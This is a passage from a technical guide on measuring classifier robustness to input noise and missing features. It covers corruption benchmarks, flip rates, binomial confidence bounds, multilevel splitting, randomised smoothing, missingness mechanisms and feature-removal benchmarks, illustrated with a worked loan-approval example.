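That conclusion may somewhat understate ResNet-50's robustness, because a more accurate network has more accuracy to lose. AlexNet was already wrong on 43.5% of clean images and ResNet-50 on 23.9%. If noise destroyed the images completely, both would guess among 1,000 labels and be wrong 99.9% of the time. ResNet-50 would then have a relative corruption error of 76.0/56.4, or about 135%, although the two networks would be equally inaccurate. More accurate networks don't always score worse on this metric, though. ResNeXt-101, a larger network with a clean error of 21.0%, scored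 62.2% on mCE and 80.1% on the relative version.

The total number of errors matters most to the lender, who pays for every wrong decision whatever caused it. The errors added by noise matter more to someone deciding whether to pay for cleaner data. Publishing the error on clean inputs alongside the error at each noise severity lets readers calculate both.

The third metric, the flip rate, is the share of noisy inputs whose predicted label differs from that of the clean input, so it needs no correct labels. Hendrycks and Dietterich call this the "flip probability" and use "flip rate" for the same number divided by AlexNet's. They measured it on a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, which contains short sequences of slightly altered images. For gradual changes such as rotation, they compared each frame with the one before it. When the photographs changed slightly in scale from frame to frame, a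 ResNet-18's predicted label changed at 15.6% of the steps.

A flip rate can measure instability that doesn't show up in accuracy. If, out of 100 predictions, noise makes five correct ones wrong and five wrong ones correct, accuracy doesn't change, but the flip rate is 10%.

### Nine networks under the same noise

The Tamil handwriting benchmark is a striking recent example of how little clean accuracy reveals about noise. It contains 90,950 images of 156 characters, written by 753 people. Preethi and colleagues fine-tuned nine networks with the same settings, using five-fold cross-validation (they trained each network five times and held out a different fifth of the images each time). They then applied ten corruptions at five severities. This is how the networks did on clean images and under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 30 on the 0–255 brightness scale, or about 0.12 on the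 0–1 scale:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with noise | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 97.57% | 97.57% | 0.00 |
| ConvNeXt | 97.82% | 97.81% | 0.01 |
| VGG16-BN | 97.00% | 96.44% | 0.56 |
| SqueezeNet | 95.74% | 94.91% | 0.83 |
| GoogLeNet | 96.33% | 94.71% | 1.62 |
| EfficientNet | 97.77% | 84.69% | 13.08 |
| RegNet | 97.73% | 68.35% | 29.38 |
| ShuffleNet | 97.27% | 11.16% | 86.11 |
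| MnasNet | 97.11% | 0.66% | 96.45 |

Guessing among 156 characters would give 0.64% accuracy, so MnasNet was about as accurate as guessing under this noise. Its accuracy averaged 0.8% over all five severities, so it can't have exceeded about 4% even at the mildest one. EfficientNet and ConvNeXt differed by 13 points on noisy images, though they were practically tied on clean ones.

With VGG16-BN as the reference, MnasNet has an mCE of 1.85, or 85% more error than the reference, but the extra error comes from two kinds of noise. Dividing MnasNet's average error on each corruption by the reference's gives a corruption error of about 7.1 on Gaussian noise and 2.9 on shot noise. Over the other eight corruptions its average is about 0.97, slightly better than the reference. MnasNet would therefore be a reasonable choice for blurred scans and a terrible one for grainy photographs, which can't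 be seen from the mCE alone.

ConvNeXt ranks first overall, with the lowest mCE (0.75), but when Preethi and colleagues reduced the contrast, its average accuracy was 61.5%, the worst of the nine networks. EfficientNet reached 96.8%. A tester whose scanner produces faint images would choose the wrong network by looking at the overall ranking, so a pass mark should apply to each kind of noise separately.

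Results also depend on whether the same writers appear in the training and test data. When Preethi and colleagues removed this overlap, EfficientNet's mCE rose from 0.88 to 1.14, going from better than the reference to worse, while ConvNeXt's stayed at 0.81. All of these corruptions are synthetic, so the benchmark doesn't establish how the networks would perform on naturally damaged documents.

### Design choices that help

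Kim and colleagues looked for design features that explain such differences. They tested 1,174 pretrained image networks on ImageNet, with and without Gaussian noise, and compared each network's rank in the two conditions. They also trained their own networks to isolate the effects of particular design choices.

Lower input resolution seems to help against noise. In each of seven pairs of vision transformers (networks that cut an image into square patches), both models used 16-pixel patches, but one had a resolution of 224 pixels and the other 384. The lower-resolution version was always less accurate on clean images and more accurate on noisy ones, by between 0.2 and 9.8 percentage points.

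The evidence that larger patches help is weaker than the rankings suggest. One transformer with 32-pixel patches rose from 1,075th to 569th under noise, but its accuracy fell by 16.5 points, almost as much as the 16.9 points lost by its counterpart with 16-pixel patches. It also remained less accurate than that counterpart, at 58.4% against 62.2%. In another family, the loss grew with patch size, from 12.3 points with 8-pixel patches to 13.3 with 16-pixel patches and 15.4 with 32-pixel patches. Networks that start near the bottom apparently tend to gain more places. Kim and colleagues have better evidence from their own ResNet-50 networks, which were more robust to noise when the first layer combined pixels over a larger area.

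Average pooling has a mathematical advantage over max pooling when inputs are noisy. Pooling replaces a small window of neighbouring values with a single number. If k values have independent noise with variance σ², the noise in their average has variance σ²/k, so averaging over a 2×2 window cuts the variance to a quarter. Max pooling keeps the largest value, which is often one that noise has pushed upwards. Replacing max pooling with average pooling in a ResNet-50 raised its accuracy on noisy aircraft photographs from 27.3% to 43.1%. On bird photographs the gain was only 0.7 percentage points, less than the variation between training runs.

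The fourth finding is that normalisation can affect accuracy under noise. Normalisation subtracts a mean from each pixel and divides the result by a constant s. Many transformers use s = 0.5, while those based on CLIP, a method that trains on images paired with text, use about 0.26. Pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 therefore has a standard deviation of 0.2 after normalisation in the first group and 0.38 in the second. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned one CLIP network on photographs of pets with each set of constants, and the larger s raised its accuracy under noise from 54.0% to 75.6%. The same change raised the accuracy of a transformer pretrained on labelled images by only one percentage point, so the constants don't fully explain accuracy under noise.

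Normalisation can also spoil a comparison between networks. If a tester adds noise of 0.1 after normalising, the equivalent pixel noise is 0.05 for s = 0.5 and 0.026 for s = 0.26. The CLIP network then receives about half as much noise as the other network and may appear more robust even when it is less robust. Adding the noise to the pixels avoids this.

### Training on the tested noise

Training on noisy images is often the most effective way to improve a noise score. Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and repeated each setting ten times. When trained only on clean images, the network had an accuracy of about 25% on test images with 20% of their pixels replaced by impulse noise. Adding the same noise to between 10% and 20% of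 the training images raised that accuracy to about 91%, while accuracy on clean images stayed above 90%.

This result is useful if you know exactly which noise the system will meet. But the test used the same kind and strength of noise as the training, so it doesn't show that the network can handle other noise. For this reason, Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions in their benchmark, and ask researchers who do it to state this clearly. They provide four extra corruptions, one for each group, for developers to use in tuning. They also cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur was not enough to handle other types.

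Training on noise can still improve robustness to other corruptions. Rusak, Schott and colleagues later found that carefully tuned training with Gaussian noise and speckle noise (which grows with the brightness of the pixel) also improved results on ImageNet-C corruptions that were absent from training. Testers have to check each time whether the benefit carries over, by keeping at least one realistic type of noise out of training. This is difficult with networks trained on huge collections of web images, which may already contain many of the corruptions that ImageNet-C was meant to introduce as new.

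### Noise that destroys the answer

Strong enough noise leaves too little information in an image to identify its label. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their severities as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing". Cohen and Gilmore extend the scale to nine levels, the last of which is pure noise. Such levels are useful for checking the test itself, since a classifier that scores well above chance on pure noise points to a bug or an information leak. They are less useful in an average because they add nearly the same error for every network, which makes good and bad networks look more alike.

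It isn't always obvious where this point lies. All nine networks in the handwriting benchmark averaged below 23% accuracy under impulse noise. A person could almost certainly read a character at the mildest level, which replaces 3% of the pixels, but the strongest level replaces 25%. Preethi and colleagues report no comparison with human readers, so it is hard to know how much of the failure is due to the networks rather than to illegible images. The simplest remedy is to show a few dozen noisy images from each level to people who don't know the answers, and to exclude from the pass mark any level at which they can't agree on the label.

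## Estimating how often noise changes a decision

Adding noise to a whole test set measures the average loss of accuracy. To find out how robust a single decision is, the tester has to keep one applicant fixed, draw the noise many times and count how often the decision changes.

### One applicant, then many

The probabilistic robustness of an input is the probability that the classifier still gives the correct label after a random perturbation from a stated distribution. If there are only two labels and the classifier is right without noise, this is one minus the flip rate.

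The loan classifier is simple enough to calculate the flip rate exactly. With debt fixed at 0.6, it approves any income between 0.55 and 1.9. (The upper limit exists because the score falls as income rises above 1, which is a monotonicity violation.) The applicant from earlier has an income of 0.8, so noise flips the decision if it lowers income by 0.25 or more, or raises it by 1.1 or more. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the probability is

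flip rate = Φ(−0.25/σ) + Φ(−1.1/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

| σ | Income too low | Income too high | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 10.6% | 0.0% | 10.6% |
| 0.4 | 26.6% | 0.3% | 26.9% |

Worst-case robustness is the size of the smallest input change that flips the decision, regardless of how probable that change is. For this applicant, it is a 0.25 drop in income, which lowers the score to 0.5. The lender should use the flip rate if errors come from rounding or delay, and the 0.25 distance if someone might choose the error deliberately.

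The two measures differ far more for images. Suppose the boundary between two labels is flat and lies 2σ away from an image with 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every value has a length of about √3,072 · σ, or 55σ, but nearly all of it runs parallel to the boundary, so it crosses the boundary in only 2.3% of draws. A change of length 2σ directly towards the boundary always reaches it. This helps explain how an image can keep its label under almost all random noise and lose it to a much smaller chosen change.

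The usual measure for a population of inputs is the average flip rate. At σ = 0.2, applicants with the same debt and incomes of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.2 have flip rates of 40.1%, 10.6% and 0.1%. The average is 16.9%, which isn't close to any of the three. A second measure is the share of inputs whose flip rate stays within a tolerance. With a tolerance of 1%, only the applicant with an income of 1.2 passes. This measure is in line with the aim that *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes as robustness to most perturbations rather than all.

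Zhang and colleagues report both measures. Their ordinarily trained ResNet-18 averaged 97.64% under the mildest noise, but only 89.82% of the images kept the correct label in at least 99% of their draws. So about a tenth of the images were noticeably fragile, which the average alone doesn't show.

### Counting flips

For most networks nobody can calculate the flip rate exactly, so the tester estimates it by plain sampling:

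1. Fix the input, the noise distribution and the number of draws n.
2. Draw n independent perturbations and run the classifier on each.
3. Count the flips k. The estimate is k/n.

The standard error of this estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true flip rate. To reduce it to a tenth of p, the tester needs about 100/p draws. That is around 16,000 draws for the applicant at σ = 0.1, and 100 million for a flip rate of one in a million.

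A pass mark calls for an upper bound as well as an estimate. The exact binomial bound is the flip rate at which k or fewer flips in n draws would have a probability of only 5%. For 1,000 draws, it works out as follows:

| Flips in 1,000 draws | Estimate | Upper bound, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.63% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 1.18% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.69% |

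The top row comes from the chance of seeing no flips, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the flip rate is p. Setting this to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The standard error is not useful here because its formula gives zero when k = 0.

Approximate bounds can also be inaccurate when there are few flips. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) recommends the exact binomial test over the common Agresti–Coull approximation. In its example, a tester gets 2 failures in 30 draws and wants to show that the failure rate is at most 1%. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.9967, which is no evidence for the claim. The approximation gives a lower bound of 1.53%, which Mu and Lim interpret as wrongly accepting the claim. But a lower bound above 1% is evidence that the rate is higher than 1%, so neither method supports the claim. The exact lower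 bound is about 1.2%, so the approximation is only somewhat overconfident. Modern software makes exact bounds just as easy to compute, so there is little reason to use anything else.

The number of draws needed for a pass depends mostly on how close the true rate is to the limit. If L is the limit, Mu and Lim's sample-size formula, with a 5% risk of each kind of error, becomes

n = (1.645 · [√(L(1 − L)) + √(p(1 − p))] / (L − p))²

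For a limit of 1%, this gives about 3,100 draws if the true rate is 0.5% and 24,000 if it is 0.8%. The applicant at σ = 0.1 has a true rate of 0.62% and needs about 6,000 draws. With the 1,000 draws in the table, a typical result of six flips gives an upper bound of 1.18%, so this applicant would probably fail the test despite meeting the requirement.

The tester has to fix n in advance. Drawing samples until the bound is good enough to pass raises the chance of a false pass above 5%, because each check is another chance to stop on results that are favorable by luck. Zhao lists several estimators that allow early stopping. Their bounds are wider but stay valid however often the tester checks them.

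With few draws, a test also can't reliably show whether an image meets a tolerance. Zhang and colleagues draw 100 perturbations per image, so an image passes the 1% tolerance with at most one failure. An image with a true failure rate of 2% would pass about 40% of the time. Even zero failures in 100 draws would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below 1% would take 299 draws without a failure.

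### Many draws on few applicants

The binomial bound for one applicant covers only that applicant. Suppose a tester takes a random sample of ten applicants, draws the noise 100 times for each and sees no flips. These 1,000 draws don't justify a bound of 0.3% for the whole population, because the sample may have missed the applicants close to the threshold. If noise regularly flipped the decisions for a fifth of all applicants, a random sample of ten would miss all of them about 11% of the time, and drawing more noise for those ten would not reveal the problem. At 95% confidence, the tester can conclude only that noise regularly flips the decisions for fewer than 26% of applicants.

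Draws on the same input are alike, and a standard formula from survey statistics measures how much this costs. For m inputs with r draws each, the draws are worth

m·r / (1 + (r − 1)·c)

independent ones. Here c is the variance of the flip rates between inputs, divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average flip rate. It is 0 if every input has the same flip rate and 1 if every input flips either always or never. The three applicants above give c ≈ 0.2. In a population like that, 100 applicants with 100 draws each are worth about 480 independent draws rather than 10,000, and even infinitely many draws on the same 100 applicants would never be worth more than about 500.

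Some networks come close to the extreme case. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) compares two networks trained on CIFAR-10. The one trained on randomly perturbed images had many test images with a robustness strictly between 0 and 1. The other used adversarial training, in which each step searches for a damaging perturbation and then trains on it. The vast majority of its test images had a robustness of either 0 or 1, so repeated draws on one image would add almost nothing to an estimate for the population.

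If inputs are plentiful, the best way to estimate the population average is to use one draw on each of many inputs. If they aren't, the tester can use several draws per input, but should calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole inputs. This method, the bootstrap, picks inputs at random with replacement, keeps all the draws for each one, recalculates the average and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. *Governance-State Corruption in Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a stress test of language-model agents, uses this method and keeps all variants of an example together. Because several examples can come from the same document, it also repeats part of the analysis by resampling whole documents. A lender with several applications from one household would have the same problem.

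Even a correct bound may not account for the choice of inputs. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) look for the error that 95% of noisy copies of a dataset don't exceed. They repeat this with increasingly strong noise, which produces a curve that shows where a network starts to deteriorate. But each copy contains the same patients or digits, so the bound covers new noise on those inputs but doesn't cover new patients, which a hospital would also want to know about.

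### Failures too rare to count

At σ = 0.05, the applicant loses the loan only if noise lowers income by five standard deviations, which happens about once in 3.5 million draws. Plain sampling would need roughly 350 million draws for a standard error of 10%. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use multilevel splitting instead, a method that breaks one rare event into a series of fairly common ones. For the loan classifier it works like this:

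1. Draw 10,000 noisy versions of the applicant and sort them by score.
2. Keep the tenth with the lowest scores, which lie below about 0.87, and record the factor 0.1.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy many times by small random steps that follow the original noise distribution, rejecting any step that takes the score back above 0.87. This spreads the copies out.
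5. Repeat from the sorting step with the new set. The cut-off falls to 0.77, 0.69, 0.63, 0.57 and 0.52.
6. When more than a tenth of the versions have scores of 0.5 or less, record their actual share, here about 0.287, and stop.

The product of the recorded shares is the estimate:

0.1⁶ × 0.287 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻⁷

The method still needs many classifier runs at this level. Webb and colleagues use 1,000 moves per copy, so each round runs the classifier ten million times, and six rounds take 60 million runs. But each further factor of ten in rarity adds only one round, whereas it multiplies the number of runs needed for plain sampling by ten. For a flip rate of one in a trillion, splitting would need a little over 100 million runs and plain sampling 100 trillion.

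Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact proof methods had already shown that, of 500 properties of this network, 172 had counterexamples and 328 had none. Splitting classified all 500 correctly. Plain sampling with ten billion draws per property found no counterexample for eight of the 172, whose counterexamples were among the rarest. It also took about three minutes per run, compared with three seconds for a typical run of splitting. On a much larger image network with about two million parameters, plain sampling took an hour per estimate and splitting took five to fifteen minutes. The results matched where both methods were feasible.

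If no failures exist, the cut-off never reaches the decision threshold, so the algorithm stops once the running product drops below a preset minimum and returns zero. That zero means the failure probability is probably below the minimum, but it doesn't prove that there are no failures. The estimate also depends on how well the random steps spread the copies. Webb and colleagues found that keeping more than a tenth could bias the result, and that images needed more steps than small inputs. The method also relies on scores worsening gradually on the way to a failure. If failures sit in an isolated pocket surrounded by confident correct answers, the early rounds may discard the few versions near it.

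Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) chose not to use splitting in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* because splitting seems to lack the formal high-probability guarantee that the binomial bound has. A tester can use splitting to find rare failures and compare classifiers, but should be careful about quoting its output as a bound. *BaB-prob* (2025) instead checks whether a network keeps the correct label with at least a required probability under Gaussian noise. It estimates some of the probabilities by sampling, with a stated confidence that exceeded 99.99% on nearly all the test problems.

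### Turning noise into a worst-case guarantee

Cohen and colleagues use random noise for a different purpose. Their method, randomised smoothing, builds a new classifier out of the old one. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the original classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent label. If the winning label has probability p under the noise, then no change to the input shorter than

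R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.894) = 1.25, for example. Length here means ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The proof considers the least favourable classifier that gives the winning label probability p, which has a flat boundary at right angles to the change in the input. Moving the input a distance d towards this boundary lowers the label's probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. The probability falls no further for any other classifier that starts at p, so the guarantee requires no knowledge of the network's internals and holds for networks of any size.

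With noise of σ = 0.2 on income alone, the loan applicant is approved 89.4% of the time, so R = 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.25, practically the same as the true distance to the threshold. In practice the tester has to estimate p. Cohen and colleagues use 100 draws to guess the winning label, then 100,000 fresh draws to calculate an exact binomial lower bound for p at 99.9% confidence. They give no guarantee if that bound is one half or less. For the applicant, a typical run would certify a radius of about 0.247. Since the noise affects only income, the guarantee doesn't cover errors in debt.

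The arithmetic behind the 3/n rule also rules out very large radii. Even if all 100,000 draws agree, the lower bound for p is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, which limits R to about 3.8σ. A larger σ raises this limit but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images as correct under any change of length up to 0.5, using a network with 67% clean accuracy. For lengths up to 3.0, they certified 12%, using a network with 44% clean accuracy. A change of length 1.0 can move one pixel value across its full range, or 1,000 pixel values by 8 steps out of 255 each.

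The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a lender who tests with smoothing and then deploys the original network has no guarantee. The smoothed classifier has to run the network many times for each decision and sometimes returns no answer. On ImageNet photographs, it returned no answer 12% of the time with 100 draws per photograph and 1% of the time with 10,000. Certifying a single photograph took 110 seconds.

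Smoothing with equal noise in every direction also assumes that a change of a given size matters equally in every feature, which is rarely true of tabular data. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes asymmetric variants, which can certify larger changes in some features than in others.

### What adversarial training improves

Zhang and colleagues built PRBench to compare training methods on worst-case and probabilistic robustness. It covers 229 models, ten network designs and seven image datasets. In most cases adversarial training, which targets worst-case robustness, also improved probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for random noise did. Those methods did not match adversarial training on worst-case robustness. The strong attacks that defeated the noise-trained network below left the adversarially trained ones with about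 45% accuracy.

These results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of up to 0.03 or 0.12 per pixel value. PGD and KL-PGD are two versions of adversarial training. The last two columns show clean accuracy multiplied by the share of labels kept, which approximates the share of all images that the network labels correctly under noise.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Label kept, 0.03 | Label kept, 0.12 | Correct overall, 0.03 | Correct overall, 0.12 |
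|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| PGD | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 99.63% | 94.72% | 87.2% | 82.9% |

The last two columns give a reason to doubt Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and their cautious suggestion that there may be little practical need for separate methods. PRBench leaves out images that a network already gets wrong without noise, so lower clean accuracy doesn't reduce the robustness score. Under mild noise, the PGD network keeps the largest share of its correct labels, but its accuracy is about nine percentage points lower than the ordinary network's. Under strong noise, the PGD network is clearly better. A lender whose real input errors are small would therefore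 lose money by choosing the network with the highest robustness score.

To reduce this drawback, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir's later paper, *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), gives less weight to the most extreme perturbations during training, so the network doesn't concentrate on rare worst cases. They report consistent gains in probabilistic robustness. Their method relies on a lower bound that is easy to follow for cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a network assigns to the correct label. When the network answers wrongly, this probability is at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.693. If the average loss under noise is 0.01, wrong answers can therefore make up at most 0.01/0.693, or about 1.4%, of draws.

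### When the noise distribution is unknown

Every flip rate depends on the distribution behind it, and a standard deviation doesn't determine a distribution. The same applicant has very different flip rates under income noise with the same mean of zero and the same standard deviation:

| Noise distribution | Flip rate, σ = 0.1 | Flip rate, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0% | 13.9% |
| Gaussian | 0.6% | 10.6% |
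| Laplace (more very small and very large errors) | 1.5% | 8.6% |
| Least favourable | 13.8% | 39.0% |

Uniform noise changes the decision least often at σ = 0.1, where it never reaches 0.25, but most often of the three named distributions at σ = 0.2, so none of the three is always the most cautious choice. The last row comes from Cantelli's inequality, which gives σ²/(σ² + 0.25²) as the highest possible probability of an error of −0.25 or lower. At σ = 0.1, noise reaches this limit if it lowers income by exactly 0.25 in 13.8% of cases and raises it by 0.04 in the rest. Real errors are unlikely to look like that, but a tester who knows only the standard deviation can't rule out any probability up to 13.8%.

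Networks show the same dependence on the noise distribution. In PRBench, the ordinary ResNet-18 kept 47.07% of its correct labels under uniform noise at the 0.12 setting, 30.6% under Gaussian noise and 29.79% under Laplace noise. The PGD network was less sensitive to the distribution, keeping 94.85%, 91.54% and 91.29%, respectively.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, address the problem by looking for the lowest robustness over a whole set of distributions, all within a maximum change per pixel. In theory the result lies between worst-case robustness and the ordinary estimate for any distribution in the set. If the set includes distributions that always produce one particular perturbation, it equals worst-case robustness. To search the set, Wang and colleagues train a mixture of several Gaussian distributions to do as much damage as possible,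 then draw noise from the trained mixture and count failures on test images. These are two of their results on CIFAR-10, for changes of up to 16/255 per pixel:

| Label kept under | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 97.21% | 94.94% |
| Gaussian noise | 95.28% | 92.42% |
| Laplace noise | 95.13% | 92.23% |
| Learned noise | 76.29% | 86.84% |
| Gradient-based attack | 3.10% | 5.80% |

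ResNet-18 is more robust than the other network under each of the familiar distributions but less robust under learned noise. A developer who compared the two with Gaussian noise alone would choose ResNet-18, which might be the wrong choice if the real noise had more structure, as vibration or motion blur does.

The estimate that Wang and colleagues call conservative can be too high, because their search may not find the most damaging noise distribution. ResNet-18 kept 84.17% of its labels when the noise could depend on the input image, compared with 73.25% when the noise had to be the same for every image. The true minimum can't be higher in the first case, because noise that ignores the image is still allowed. The search must therefore have missed more damaging distributions, so 84.17% is only an upper limit on the minimum. The standard deviations they report, about 0.04 points over ten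 runs, are also much smaller than the uncertainty from the choice of test images, which could be as large as 0.45 points for the 76.29% estimate.

The lender has already compared a sample of recorded debts with what people actually owed, so the tester can draw noise directly from those differences instead of guessing the whole distribution. A similar comparison would work for income. Using real errors preserves any skew or clumping that a Gaussian would smooth away. However, a sample of 200 past errors contains very few large ones, and only large errors can change the decision for an applicant far from the threshold. Running the test again with a heavier-tailed distribution shows how much the result depends on errors the lender hasn't seen yet.

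## Removing features and measuring the damage

A noisy debt figure is usually close to the true one, but a missing figure could have been anything. Most removal tests replace it with the feature's mean in the training data, and a different substitute can change the result. The tester also has to choose which values to remove, based on why values go missing in practice.

### Why values go missing

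Statisticians distinguish three missingness mechanisms by what affects the chance that a value is missing. The hospital examples below come from *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models*.

| Mechanism | The chance depends on | Hospital example | Loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing in the data | A backlog in the laboratory | The connection to the credit bureau drops for an hour |
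| Missing at random | Only values that are present | Sicker patients get more tests, and the record shows how sick they are | The bureau knows little about young applicants, and the form gives their age |
| Missing not at random | The missing values too | Sicker patients get more tests, but nobody recorded how sick they are | People with large debts leave the field blank |

Let *x* be all the values and *m* a list of which ones are missing. Values are missing "completely at random" if f(m | x) = f(m), and "at random" if f(m | x) = f(m | the observed part of x). *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* uses a broader definition of "completely at random" that also includes values whose chance of being missing depends only on recorded predictors in the model. Because definitions differ, a test report should state the removal rule as well as its name.

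The missingness mechanism can change the result a lot. Suppose a lender lets the loan classifier decide when the debt is missing, and fills in the average debt, 0. Every applicant with an income of 0.8 and a missing debt then scores 1.6 and gets the loan. With the true debts, the classifier would refuse those whose debt is 1.1 or more. If debts follow a normal distribution (only roughly true, since they can't be negative) and go missing completely at random, that is 13.6% of the applicants with a gap. If the gaps belong to the 30% of applicants with the highest debts, the figure is 45%.

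The lender can't tell from the recorded data alone whether values are missing at random or not at random, because the answer depends on the missing values. To find out, it would have to get the true debts of some applicants who left the field blank.

### Choosing which features to remove

The simplest design removes one feature at a time from every test input and records the loss of accuracy. It needs only one run per feature, but it can miss the importance of features that carry the same information. If a classifier receives both monthly salary and annual income, removing either may barely affect accuracy, while removing both could lower it sharply.

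A tester can also remove features cumulatively, in order of importance. Removing the most important first shows how quickly accuracy can fall, and removing the least important first shows how many features the classifier could do without. Removing random subsets shows the typical damage if features fail independently. Features often fail together, so the tester should also remove whole groups that share a source, such as all the features from a credit bureau.

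The number of feature subsets a tester could remove grows quickly with the number of features. With ten features there are 45 ways to remove two, 252 ways to remove five and 1,023 possible removals in all, so the tester can run every one. With 50 features there are more than ten billion ways to remove ten, so the tester has to sample.

Averaging over the subsets can hide a serious failure. Suppose a lender's classifier has ten features, and removing a pair of them lowers accuracy by 2 points for 44 of the 45 pairs and by 30 points for the remaining pair, the two income features. The average loss is only 2.6 points, but if both income features come from the same payroll service, accuracy drops by 30 points whenever that service fails. A test report should therefore name the worst subset and give its loss beside the mean.

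A random sample will probably miss the worst subset. After 10,000 draws, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.03% of all subsets are worse than the worst one sampled, but with ten billion subsets that could still be up to three million. A greedy search may do better. It removes the most damaging feature, then whichever feature does the most further damage, and so on, though it can overlook the two income features because neither looks important alone. The tester should measure the worst subset found again on fresh test data, since the largest of many noisy measurements is usually a bit too large.

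### Gaps that depend on the data

Lee, Kang and Kim (2025), in *MIRRAMS*, give a recipe for making values go missing at random in any table with standardised features:

1. Pick 30% of the features and delete each of their values with probability α.
2. For every other feature, draw random weights and compute a weighted sum of the row's values in the picked features, counting deleted values as 0.
3. Turn the sum into a probability between 0 and 1, and rescale so that the average over all rows is α.
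4. Delete the value with that probability.

To make values go missing not at random, they include all the features in the sum, even the one whose value may be deleted. This is a weak version of the mechanism, because in a table with 57 features, such as their spam dataset, a value is only one of the 57 terms that determine whether it is deleted. The results also hardly differ from those for values missing at random. With 30% of the test values missing, XGBoost's average AUC over ten datasets was 75.33% for "at random" and 75.22% for "not at random".

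A more direct test hides values above a threshold. Mazrouei (2026), in *When Does Self-Supervised Pretraining Help Tabular Models?*, tested neural networks on 14 classification tasks in two ways. One test hid each value with a probability of 30%. The other hid every numerical value above the 70th percentile of its column, so the highest values all became averages, as in the example of the undisclosed debts.

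Mazrouei used these tests to compare networks trained from scratch with networks pretrained to reconstruct hidden values. Pretraining raised AUC by 0.0086 on complete test data, 0.0245 with random gaps and 0.0418 with the high values hidden. Neither of the gains with missing values was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and they shrink to 0.0144 and 0.0300 when one dataset on steel annealing is excluded. Mazrouei also doesn't report how much each network's score dropped relative to complete data, so the results don't show which kind of gap does more damage, although the two tests would suit that question well.

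### Twenty-four models with missing features

Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *TabFSBench*, removed features from 12 datasets. Four of the datasets have two labels, four have three or four labels, and four ask for a number instead of a label. They range from 150 irises to 83,733 rows. The 24 models come from four families:

- three gradient-boosted tree models, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before
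- 18 neural networks
- one general language model, Llama 3 8B
- two language models adapted to tables, TabLLM and UniPredict

Cheng and colleagues tested four kinds of removal: single features, the most relevant features first, the least relevant features first, and random subsets. They measured relevance by a feature's correlation with the correct answer. They replaced each removed feature with its training mean or, for categorical features, the most common value. For random removal, they tried at most 10,000 subsets of each size and reported the mean result but not the worst.

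These are some of their results for the four datasets with two labels. The losses are relative, so a loss of 31% would reduce an accuracy of 80% to about 55%. The ranks compare all 24 models by accuracy.

| Model | 20% removed | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Rank, complete data | Rank, 80% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (trees) | 6.5% | 19.2% | 24.9% | 31.0% | 35.3% | 5 | 22 |
| XGBoost (trees) | 7.6% | 21.8% | 26.1% | 32.8% | 37.5% | 3 | 24 |
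| CatBoost (trees) | 3.5% | 10.5% | 15.5% | 23.8% | 33.2% | 2 | 5 |
| MLP (plain network) | 2.4% | 6.2% | 10.7% | 18.5% | 27.1% | 13 | 8 |
| SAINT (network) | 1.6% | 4.2% | 7.2% | 14.2% | 24.7% | 8 | 3 |
| ModernNCA (network) | 16.1% | 27.1% | 30.1% | 32.9% | 35.7% | 1 | 23 |
| TabLLM (language model) | 2.2% | 4.2% | 5.6% | 6.6% | 8.0% | 9 | 1 |

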